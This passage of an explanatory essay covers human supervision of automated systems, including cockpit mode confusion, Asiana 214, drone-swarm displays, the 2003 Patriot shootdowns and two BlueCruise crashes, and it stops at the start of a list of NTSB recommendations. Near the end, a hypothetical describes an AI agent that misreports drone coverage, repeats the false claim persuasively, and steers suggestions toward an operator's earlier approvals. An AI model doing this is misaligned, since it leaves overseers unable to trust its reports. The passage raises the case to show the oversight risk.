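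Sarter and Woods blamed weak feedback and faulty mental models. The information a pilot needed was usually somewhere in the cockpit, but part of it might be on the autopilot panel and part on a computer page nobody had open. They also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 in a simulator. The crews soon learned recipes for standard tasks, but many could not explain why the recipes worked. A pilot who could describe what the automatic throttles did in a normal takeoff might not be able to predict what they would do in an aborted one.

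These difficulties were worst when pilots switched between kinds of automatic control, which they did most often during the busy climb and descent. Pilots who switch off all the automation at least know that they are flying the plane themselves. Sarter and Woods later pointed out, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), that a flexible system requires its supervisor to know more about how it works and to keep track of which mode it is in. Barshi, who writes on aviation safety, considers the problem still unsolved.

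### How many combinations there are to learn

Each additional on-off setting doubles the number of combinations, so ten settings have 1,024 combinations and twenty have 1,048,576. An operator who studied one combination a minute without stopping would need about 17 hours for ten settings and about two years for twenty.

An operator can often predict what a system will do without learning every combination of its settings. Someone with ten lamps on ten separate switches can predict all 1,024 combinations from ten facts, which are the lamps that each switch controls. If the settings interact, so that what one switch does depends on the others, those ten facts are no longer enough, and the designer has to decide which combinations the operator needs to tell apart.

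Heymann and Degani note in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* that no display can show everything. A complete description of the machine would overwhelm the user with detail. They ask for an interface that is correct, meaning that the user can do the task with it, and no more detailed than that requires.

One example is a vehicle transmission with eight internal states, which the display groups into low, medium and high gear. The display always shows the current gear correctly, but the driver can't predict what will happen when they push the lever up from low. The transmission shifts to medium from two of the low states and to high from the third. To make the shift predictable, the display must also mark that third state. It doesn't need to distinguish between the other two, because the next upward shift is the same from both.

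### Degani and Heymann's formal check

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a way to find such faults systematically in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). It has four steps.

1. Model the machine. The designer lists its states and the events that move it from one to another, including the events that the machine triggers by itself.
2. Decide what the user must know. The designer sorts the machine's states into classes that the user has to tell apart, such as "the car is steering" and "the driver is steering".
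3. Model the user's information. This second model contains only what the user can learn from the display, the manual and training. Some machine events have their own indication, some share one (a single chime for a dirty camera and a failed sensor, say), and some have none.
4. Run the two models together. Starting with both in their initial states, the designer follows every possible event and writes down each pair of states that results.

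The designer then checks the pairs for three kinds of fault. In an error state, the user's model gives the wrong class, so the user would believe the car is steering when it isn't. In a blocking state, the machine can do something visible that the user's model does not include. In an augmenting state, the user's model includes something the machine will not do, such as responding to a button that has no effect.

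This procedure idealizes the user's model of the system by assuming that the user has read the whole manual, remembers all of it and never looks away from the display. If the system can still surprise this user, it can surprise any other user too.

### Checking a small driving assistant

A hypothetical driving assistant with one button can either steer and hold speed or only hold speed. When the lane markings fade, it stops steering without any signal, and it starts again when they return. To keep the example simple, we assume drivers switch it on only where the markings are clear.

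| The car's state | Driver presses the button | Markings fade | Markings return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Steers and holds speed | No change | No change |
| Steers and holds speed | Off | Holds speed only | No change |
| Holds speed only | Off | No change | Steers and holds speed |

The driver always needs to know whether the car is steering and whether it is holding speed, so each of the three states belongs to its own class. The display shows only "off" or "active". According to the manual, an active assistant steers and holds speed, and the button switches it on and off.

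Running the two models together along one journey gives these pairs:

| Event | What the car does | What the driver has reason to believe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Off | Match |
| Driver presses the button | Steers and holds speed | Steers and holds speed | Match |
| Markings fade | Holds speed only | Steers and holds speed | Error state |
| Markings return | Steers and holds speed | Steers and holds speed | Match |

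The third pair is the error state. The display still shows "active", which is true in a sense, and the driver has no reason to touch the wheel. On a straight road the markings may fade and return many times without consequences, and each time the driver becomes a little more confident in a mistaken belief. The mistake has consequences when the markings fade in a bend.

The obvious repair is to add a new indication, "speed only", that appears when the car stops steering. When the designer runs the check again, the error state is gone, but there is now a blocking state because the display can change to "speed only" and the manual doesn't mention that indication. A driver who sees it for the first time at 110 km/h has to guess what it means.

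The designer then writes a new page for the manual. Suppose the first draft includes an instruction for the driver to pull a lever to restart the steering. A third run of the check finds an augmenting state, because the lever does nothing until the markings return. The designer deletes the sentence about the lever and runs the check again. It now covers three pairs of states and five changes between those pairs, and the two models agree in all of them.

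The whole check is worth rerunning after each repair. Changes to an interface can introduce new errors and conflict with what users have already learned, according to the summary of a US research grant on Grantome. The second danger applies to the repaired assistant, because someone who drove the old version for a year learned that nothing on the display needed watching and may miss the new indication.

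The check also doesn't cover whether the operator would notice the message or see it early enough to act. A pale grey "speed only" message in a corner of the dashboard would pass, and so would one that appears just as the car stops steering, halfway round the bend. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) go further and ask that people be able to see what the automation will do next, which calls for a different kind of display.

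Three states are easy to check by hand. For larger machines, a computer can follow the pairs, even thousands of them. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu reviewed a family of such techniques in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. Accidents often come from combinations of conditions that nobody thought to try in a simulator. A formal check tries every combination in the model, but it can't find problems that depend on something the model leaves out.

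### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. The plane's autothrottle, which can adjust the engines to hold a chosen speed, was in a mode that did not control speed, and nobody in the cockpit had noticed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The aircraft was well above the proper path five nautical miles out. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the autopilot panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which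 put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD.

HOLD has a sensible purpose. In older aircraft, NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains, a pilot had to disconnect the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly. In HOLD, the autothrottle yields when it detects the pilot's hand on the levers, but from then on the pilot must control the speed.

One more action could have restored automatic speed control by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, which shows on the display how to steer the aircraft. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off on a visual approach and then turning one back on. When the autopilot is disconnected, having both off at the same time resets the autothrottle to control speed again. On this approach, the crew used the switches in a slightly different order, and the two were never off together. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides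 for the board's hearing, records that the 777's manuals did not mention this use of the switches.

At 500 feet, the speed was the correct 137 knots, but it was still falling. The engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700, which put it 25 seconds from the ground. At about 200 feet, the crew realized that they were low and slow. They began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when the speed was down to about 110 knots and the aircraft could no longer climb away.

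The formal check would class this as an error state, because the pilot expected the autothrottle to control the speed and it was not doing so. But the cockpit display distinguished HOLD from the modes that control speed, so the system might have passed a check that assumed a perfectly informed pilot. The NTSB found that the real pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together, and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described them inadequately. The check therefore has to use the manual as written, including its gaps. Some gaps are large. Boeing left an entire flight-control function out of the pilots' manual for the 737 MAX, for example.

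Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have kept holding the speed, according to *NTSB* (2014), a report by the Boston broadcaster GBH. The NTSB put more weight on the crew. The probable cause it identified included the crew's handling of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the automation's complexity and fatigue as contributing factors.

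The NTSB's ordering is defensible, because a crew who watched the airspeed could have saved the aircraft without understanding HOLD. Asiana's own rules also required the crew to abandon the approach at 500 feet. But Asiana's complaint has some merit, because automatic speed control is most valuable when a crew is too busy to watch the speed, and this crew lost it while they were busy. The low-speed alarm was little help, since its designers had intended it for cruising flight, when a pilot has height to spare. The NTSB called for a simpler design as well as better training.

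### When the system is learned

Degani and Heymann's check starts from a complete list of the machine's states, which nobody can write for a learned system such as a neural network. Engineers can still list the modes of the ordinary software around the network, and the check is worth running on that part. In the driving assistant, that part includes the button, the three states and the display.

The check can't examine the event called "markings fade". In a real car, the assistant stops steering when its network no longer detects the markings, which isn't the same as the markings fading. The network might classify a line of fresh tar as a lane marking and follow it towards the verge. The display would show "active", the car would be steering, and the driver would believe it was. Every pair of states would match, but the driver still couldn't predict where the car was going.

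An operator in this position needs some idea of where the system goes wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, calls the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Their experiments showed that people's mental models, and the performance of person and machine together, depended on how simple this boundary was and how consistently the system failed beyond it. An operator can easily learn that a system misreads black parcels, and act on it. It is hard to discover that the system misreads about a third of dark, shiny parcels when the lamp is on the left, and an operator who did discover this would still not know which of those parcels to check.

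Language models are a difficult case because people judge them as they would judge a person. A person who can solve a hard physics problem can surely do long division, but a language model that solves the same problem may not be able to. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people inferring one ability from another, across 79 kinds of task, for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them. People who see a weaker model fail at easy questions are less likely to give it hard ones.

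The model's own explanations can make its accuracy harder to judge. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal measure of confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the size of these effects may have changed, but people probably still judge an answer by how well it reads.

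### When an update spoils what the operator has learned

Even a correct mental model becomes outdated when the system changes. This was already a problem with software that engineers wrote line by line. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline was running three slightly different versions of the flight management software. Pilots submitted 54 reports about the computer rejecting data, mostly because a format that worked in one aircraft did not work in another. The computer displayed only "Invalid Entry", often when the crew were short of time, and the confusion sometimes contributed to the aircraft straying from its assigned altitude.

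An update to a learned system can do harm even when the new version is more accurate, as Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). As an invented example, suppose that software judges from photographs whether each of 100 parcels is damaged. The old version gets 80 right, and its 20 errors are all on black parcels. The inspector has learned this, so she examines every black parcel herself and never makes a mistake. Together they get all 100 right.

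The new version gets 90 of the 100 parcels right, up from 80. Five of its errors are on black parcels and five are on silver ones, which the old version handled perfectly. The inspector still examines the black parcels and trusts the software with the silver ones, so the team misses the five silver errors and its score falls from 100 to 95.

Bansal and colleagues proposed a score for this called compatibility, the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 75 out of 80, or 94%, but the missing 6% contains all of the team's errors. When the researchers retrained models for three high-stakes kinds of prediction in the ordinary way, the updates were not compatible, because ordinary training rewards a correct answer equally whether or not the user already relied on the model in that case.

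Their remedy was to add a second term, λ*D*, to the usual measure of error in training, where *D* counts the new version's errors only on cases that the old version got right. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ makes the new version more likely to get those same cases right, but can reduce overall accuracy. The parcel company might accept 88 right answers instead of 90 if all 12 errors were on black parcels, where the inspector would catch them.

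This work used small prediction models. A company that rents a large language model usually can't retrain it to suit its staff's existing habits, but it can run the old and new versions on the same cases before switching and pick out those that only the old version got right. If those cases have something in common, the company can tell its staff, for example, to check the silver parcels too from Monday. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists how to keep people aware of changes in a learning system as a subject that still needs research.

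If the new errors have nothing in common, the company can't give staff a rule for predicting them, and staff have to relearn the system from experience. The company can check their progress by showing them a few dozen new cases and asking, before they see the software's answer, whether it will be right. An inspector who expects it to be right on every silver parcel is still relying on what they learned from last month's version.

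## Keeping the operator's picture of the situation current

An operator needs to know what a system is doing now as well as how it behaves in general. A rescuer who has learned that a search drone misses people under trees can use that knowledge only if she knows when the drone is over a wood. Suppose the search for the missing hiker now has six drones and one operator. She has to keep track of each drone's position and plan, among many other things.

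### What the operator needs to know besides the task

Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* divides the awareness that a person working with AI needs into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. Taskwork awareness concerns the job itself, such as which ground a drone search has yet to cover and where fog is coming in. Agent awareness concerns the machine's state, limits and plans, for example that drone 4 is low on battery, can't see through the trees below it and will land in six minutes.

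Teamwork awareness is knowing who is doing what. The operator needs to know whether drone 5 will take over drone 4's strip when drone 4 goes home, or is waiting for her to decide. She also needs to know whether her colleague on the ridge has already looked at the warm patch that drone 2 reported. If each of them thinks the other has checked it, nobody will, even though both know where it is.

In older systems the division of work was often fixed, so operators could learn it once. The National Academies point out that when tasks can pass between person and machine during the work, operators must also keep track of who is currently doing what. They define team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their responsibilities require. By that standard, the team falls short if the colleague on the ridge knows about the fog but the operator who plans the routes does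 not. The Academies recommend displays tailored to each role, with filters that let one person briefly see the information another is working from.

### What the system needs to know about the operator

The drones' software also needs some information about the operator. The most useful facts are often simple, such as which alerts she has opened and which drone she is flying by hand. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a mixed-reality display for one person supervising drones that inspect buildings. When the operator flies one drone manually, the others continue on their own, resolving conflicts between their routes and returning home or holding position if something serious goes wrong. The only information this requires about the operator is which drone she is flying, and that is certain because she selected it herself.

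Fatigue and overload are harder to detect. If the software holds back minor alerts when it estimates that the operator is too busy, the operator can't tell whether silence from drone 3 means that all is well or that an alert is waiting. The display should at least show how many alerts are waiting. The National Academies treat it as an open question whether a system performs better when it tracks the operator's state, and how to help people follow the changes it makes as a result.

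They also suggest that a system may need a model of its own performance and limits so that it can alert the operator in time. For example, a drone that measures how much of the ground its camera can see could report that an area needs a search on foot.

### Showing what happens next and explaining what happened

Designers use "transparency" in two opposite senses, according to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). In one, a remote-controlled robot is transparent if its operator can work as though the machinery were not there. In the other, which applies here, a system is transparent if people can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, which are almost exactly the questions Wiener's pilots kept asking.

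Endsley distinguishes transparency from explanation. Transparency best supports situation awareness when it covers the present and the near future. Explanations of AI are mainly about the past and help people build a mental model. When drone 4 turns back, a message such as "returning, battery 24%, landing in 6 minutes" gives the operator time to send another drone to finish the strip. An explanation that evening of how a headwind drained the battery comes too late to help with that search, but it may lead her to plan shorter flights on the next windy day.

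An operator needs both short messages and longer explanations, at different times. A paragraph about headwinds in the middle of a search takes up attention she needs for the other five drones. But if she only ever sees the short message, she may never learn why drones keep returning early.

### From decisions to a display

A drone produces far more data than anyone can watch, and a designer who starts from the data tends to put most of it on the screen. Endsley's alternative is a process called SA Oriented Design, which she has applied to automated driving in a Tesla. A simple procedure in the same spirit starts from the operator's decisions:

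1. List the decisions the operator has to make while the system is running.
2. Write down the facts each decision needs, including what is likely to happen next.
3. Give each fact a source, and check whether anything besides the system itself can confirm it.
4. Give each fact a moment, which may be all the time, when something changes, or just before the system acts.
5. Add the system's confidence and its next action wherever the decision depends on them.

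For the operator with six drones, part of the result might look like this:

| Decision | Facts it needs | Source | When to show them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to send a drone that is about to finish | Ground searched, ground the camera couldn't see, where the other drones are going | Flight and camera records from all six | Always on the map, with a reminder two minutes before the drone finishes |
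| Whether to accept "nothing found" | How often the detector finds people in that kind of terrain | Trials with volunteers in fields and woods | With the report |
| Whether to look at a possible find | Image, place, confidence, how long the drone can stay | The drone | At once, with a sound |
| Whether to overrule a drone | What it is doing, what it will do next and why | Flight software, with live video as a check | Before it acts, early enough to cancel |
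| Whether somebody else is dealing with a report | Who has taken it | A button that each rescuer presses | When somebody takes it or gives it up |

The second row shows why confidence matters. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that the hiker is in a particular wood, and the detector finds only 40% of people under trees. If the drone reports nothing, the chance is still (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8), or 13%. In an open field with the same starting chance, where the detector finds 95% of people, the chance drops to about 1%. A map that marks both areas with the same green tick hides this tenfold difference. The detection rates have to come from trials because the detector can't give a confidence score to a person its camera never saw.

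Showing operators the system's next action in advance gives them a chance to stop it. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search-and-rescue prototype in which a language model breaks a spoken or written command into steps. The operator previews and approves the drones' movements before they begin, and afterwards gets a short summary of what the drones did. This is a position paper, so it has no trial data on operator performance. It also warns that strong alerts can narrow attention. For example, an operator watching a flashing alert for drone 2 may not notice that drone 5 has stopped.

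Xu and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their main view, a miniature three-dimensional model of the site. In early versions, selecting a drone made the model centre on it, rotate, zoom in and follow it. This was quick, but pilots said they lost track of the wider mission. In the final version, the model zooms more gently and sits beside a flat map that gives a stable overview and a board that lists every drone's status. A drone under manual control has the same yellow marker on the model and the map, and the board labels it "Manual", so the operator doesn't have to work out whether two views agree.

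Six experienced pilots tried the system in simulated inspections with up to 15 drones. They could maintain their awareness with five to ten drones, but with more they shifted towards waiting for something to go wrong and then reacting. These numbers may not apply to the hiker example, since the study had only six pilots and the drones followed planned routes around known buildings. The shift towards reacting is more useful to a designer, because an operator who only reacts has no current picture of the situation. Each alert therefore has to include where the drone is, what it was doing and what it will do if she doesn't answer.

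### Whether showing more helps

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published between 2000 and January 2021 that compared more and less transparent versions of a system in safety-critical work. Out of 1,714 search results, 17 studies qualified. Their findings depended on what people had to do:

| What people did | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
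| Judged the system's proposals | 6 | One study, where the result depended on the measure | No change | Better choices in three studies, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervised and stepped in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, higher in one study | Mostly better, worse in one experiment |
| Only watched | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | One study, no change |

Transparency therefore seems to help most when people have a decision to make. The evidence is thin, though, because 12 of the 17 studies used students or other people without experience of the job, and some had as few as ten participants.

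The exception among the supervision studies matters because the participants were licensed nuclear operators. In two experiments, Skraaning and Jamieson put information about the automation next to the equipment it controlled, or had the system announce what it was doing. Operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported that the work was less complex. In a third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant, and extra screens showed its past and current activities. Operators with those screens noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of its data. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators had trouble watching the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate screens drew their attention. The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the placement of the information, so the comparison can't show which mattered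 more. The results are still a good reason to put a drone's plan on the map of the ground it is searching.

More information can also make people too ready to agree with the machine. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. A program recommended one, and it was right 80% of the time. In the more transparent version, students could also see how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account, so an attentive student could spot a missing factor or a wrong sum.

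In the first experiment, with 73 students, the extra information raised the acceptance rate for correct recommendations from 88% to 92%, or about three more good decisions in every 100 missions. The students were not reliably better at rejecting wrong recommendations. The researchers found the same pattern when they pooled this experiment with five others they had run. Transparency made decisions more accurate overall, faster and less demanding, but the gain in accuracy came from accepting good advice. People also became more inclined to agree whether the advice was good or bad.

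A display that makes the operator more likely to agree with the system could do harm when wrongly agreeing is much worse than wrongly refusing, even if it raises the share of decisions she gets right. In the search for the hiker, rejecting a correct "nothing found" wastes twenty minutes, while accepting a wrong one could leave the hiker to die.

Researchers have tried several ways to make people check more carefully, with little success:

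- **Letting people choose.** Students who could ask for the extra information did so on only about 41% of missions, mostly the ones they found difficult. They were no more accurate than when the researchers set the level of information for them.
- **Telling people to be careful.** In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), transparency again improved accuracy and speed and reduced workload. Prompts to slow down and check the display, which appeared when participants trusted the advice too much or too little, did not improve accuracy.
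- **Showing confidence.** Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, labelled each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident for about half of their 131 participants. At the lower level, people rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, so there was no overall gain.

The result for confidence labels is a reason for caution about the fifth step of the design procedure. The detection rates in the drone example give the operator more information than a two-level label does, but a designer would still have to test whether the operator uses them well.

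*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) found that extra information made people more accurate only if they had good control of their attention. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

Touch cues can give operators information without adding to the screen. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had people watch for hazards around autonomous ground and aerial vehicles. Participants rated their own awareness higher with touch cues, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual cues only, and the touch cues did not increase workload. But in one of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency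 improved people's answers to questions about the situation without changing their scores on the same self-rating scale, so the scale may partly measure how confident people feel.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down an American F/A-18 and a British Tornado, killing three aircrew. A Patriot also wrongly tracked an American F-16, which attacked the battery's radar without hurting anyone. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, which fits that figure, since two aircraft out of eleven targets is 18%.

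The Patriot missile system's computers use radar data to classify approaching objects, and the crew see the result as an icon, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends coded signals that friendly aircraft should answer. If the computers misclassify a friendly aircraft and its answer doesn't get through, the crew see a clear but false picture.

A classifier can be very accurate overall and still show friendly aircraft as missiles too often. Suppose that 10,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery and the software mistakes one in 5,000 for a missile, while correctly identifying all ten real missiles that arrive. It has classified all but two of 10,010 objects correctly, but two of the twelve missile icons, or one in six, are friendly aircraft. A crew who knew only the overall accuracy would have no reason to doubt any of the missile icons.

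The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated the Patriot's performance. SpaceNews, citing the report's summary, said the board thought the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board also found that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that the military could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes a passage from the report in which the board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

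The crews were also poorly prepared. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

A greater role for operators would help only if they also had evidence independent of the classification they were supposed to judge. Otherwise, they could only approve the label the system displayed. The third step of the design procedure would have exposed this gap, because the decision to fire depends on what the object is, and the crew had too little information about that from sources other than the Patriot. Data from another radar, or a reliable plot of friendly aircraft, would have given them grounds to disagree with the classification.

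### When the system's plans keep changing

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that newer AI agents lack the stable purpose of a Patriot battery. An agent may revise its plan halfway through a task, and its fluent reports may have little evidence behind them. Its goals, tools and memory may also change between sessions, so that the same agent behaves differently.

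The usual theory of team awareness assumes that partners who keep comparing what they know will correct their differences. Lou and colleagues argue that with such agents, repeated updating may widen those differences, and that people may share the agent's picture while losing real control over it. The same four researchers were more optimistic a year earlier in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which held that continuous feedback keeps shared awareness responsive to change. The later paper is a theoretical commentary, so it can't show how often updating fails in practice, but its argument can be tested against the drone search.

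Keeping the operator's picture current is harder when the drones' plans change, but it is still possible. If each drone changes its plan at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that the operator is still right about a given drone's plan *t* minutes after she last checked is e<sup>−t/10</sup>. After five minutes it is 61%, and the chance that she is right about all six is only 5%, so checking every five minutes is not often enough. But if each drone sends a message before changing its plan, her picture is out of date only until she notices the message.

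The argument is stronger when the agent is the only source of updates. Suppose an agent coordinating the drones reports that they have covered the wood, but they skipped a strip. Each later summary repeats the claim, and the operator becomes more certain of it. This is the same as the Patriot problem, except that the agent can present the error in a persuasive paragraph instead of an icon. The map on her display would show the missed strip if it were drawn from the drones' flight records instead of the agent's summary.

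Agents that adapt to their operators could cause the kind of divergence Lou and colleagues have in mind. Suppose the agent first suggests searching the ridges, and the operator agrees because she has no better idea. The agent records that she prefers ridges and suggests more of them. She assumes the agent keeps suggesting ridges because it has evidence about them, so she approves those too. They agree more after every exchange, even though the hiker is in the valley. Flight records can't reveal this mistake, because the drones did search the ridges. The display would have to show why the agent made each suggestion and mark those based only on her earlier approvals.

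An experiment could test the claim by having an agent change its plans at known times, then pausing the simulation to compare the operators' beliefs with the log. If Lou and colleagues are right, operators who rely only on the agent's updates should sometimes become less accurate as they receive more of them. Operators who can also see the flight records should at least know which ground the drones have covered.

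## Keeping the supervisor attentive and in practice

People look less at systems that rarely fail, and a good display doesn't help an operator who has stopped looking at it. Operators stop looking partly because attention fades over a long watch, as Bainbridge pointed out. Alert, well-trained people also stop, because they almost never find a problem.

### Why people stop watching

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on this problem in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found that people monitor a machine poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. People shift their attention from the reliable machine to tasks that seem to need it more, and they are usually right to do so.

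A pharmacist might check 400 packs of pills a day, spending ten seconds on each. If the machine that fills them gets one pack in 10,000 wrong, she finds a wrong pack about once every 25 working days, after some 28 hours of checking. A single day without errors gives her good reason to trust the machine, because if it got one pack in 100 wrong, the chance of 400 correct packs in a row would be less than 2%.

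One busy week she starts checking only every tenth pack, which saves her an hour a day. She now finds a wrong pack about once a year (250 working days), while nine others go out to patients. Unless somebody reports those nine, the machine will seem to have improved since she cut back her checks. Each skipped check saves her ten seconds and has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an error through.

She may also miss errors in the packs she does check, because people are worse at seeing what they don't expect. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) cites two laboratory studies of this effect in driving. When half the video clips contained a hazard, people missed about 20% of the hazards in clips lasting less than half a second. When only 1% of the clips did, people missed 57%.

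Drivers also differ in how much they think a system can do. In a survey of owners of partly automated cars, also cited by the NTSB, between 12% and 52% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, depending on the manufacturer. A system's design, and perhaps its marketing, therefore seems to affect how closely people watch it.

### The BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB was investigating two crashes eight days apart in 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on approved motorways without the driver's hands on the wheel. The driver must still watch the road at all times, and a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking.

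In San Antonio on 24 February, the Ford was doing 75 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford's driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The car had warned him to look at the road twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash.

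The camera system recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver spent one second in five looking at the road, yet the system classed him as attentive throughout. It gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look at the screen for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking away without triggering a warning. The driver in this case told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," and later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

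The car didn't brake either. Above 65 mph, its cruise control ignores stationary vehicles by design, because Ford worried it would mistake signs and bridges for cars and brake for no reason. The separate automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not activate. Ford told investigators that it would not expect braking systems of that generation to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle at night and at such speeds.

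On 3 March in Philadelphia, a driver stopped in the left lane of a motorway to help another whose car had broken down. A Ford hit the rear car at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both men. The Ford had warned its driver to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, its camera system recorded with high confidence that she was looking through the windscreen.

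A picture from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position and asked him to look at a phone. The system classed him as looking at the road whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera was too low to detect that the phone was between his eyes and the windscreen.

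The Ford's sensors first detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence score of 0, and emergency braking requires a 5. The Ford's software requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second. Investigators don't know whether the warning sounded, but it would have been too late anyway.

### Alcohol, phones and design

Alcohol played a different part in each crash. The San Antonio police found no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking, but the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 g/dL, about four times the legal standard for impairment. That may explain why his car was stopped in the lane. The NTSB estimated that the Ford's driver in the Philadelphia crash had a level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, and a blood test also found cannabis.

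The evidence about phones is weaker. The San Antonio driver made no calls and sent no texts on one phone in the three hours before the crash, but investigators couldn't get the records for his second. The distraction they could establish was the car's own screen. The Philadelphia driver wasn't calling or texting when she crashed. Investigators had no access to her phone and inferred from the picture and her lack of response that she was using it. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that she told a state trooper she might have passed out, although both her eyes were open in the picture.

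Ford's design allowed both drivers to stop watching, and its speed settings mattered in Philadelphia. The car had an optional function that adjusts its speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise could run without it. A driver using the function could still choose to go up to 20 mph over the limit, which would have let the car enter the work zone at 65 mph. The Ford was going about 27 mph over, so the function was almost certainly off. At the 45 mph limit, the driver would have had a clear view of the stopped car for nearly eight seconds instead of five, and the automatic systems would have been more likely to help.

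The NTSB also criticized Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise. That is a reasonable criticism of the design, but it doesn't explain these crashes, because neither driver had switched the system off.

The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence against the design than the Philadelphia one. In San Antonio, an apparently sober driver who knew the car well failed to notice a vehicle on a lit, straight road, and the monitoring system gave no warning about where he was looking. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and doing 72 mph through a work zone, and might have crashed in any car. We can't tell from either crash whether BlueCruise causes more crashes than it prevents.

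The NTSB found that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, the driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, and the NTSB attributed that distraction to overreliance on the automation. The car's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane contributed. In Philadelphia, the driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The NTSB attributed her distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed and Ford's failure to combine BlueCruise properly with the function that limits speed also contributed.

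The NTSB made six new recommendations:

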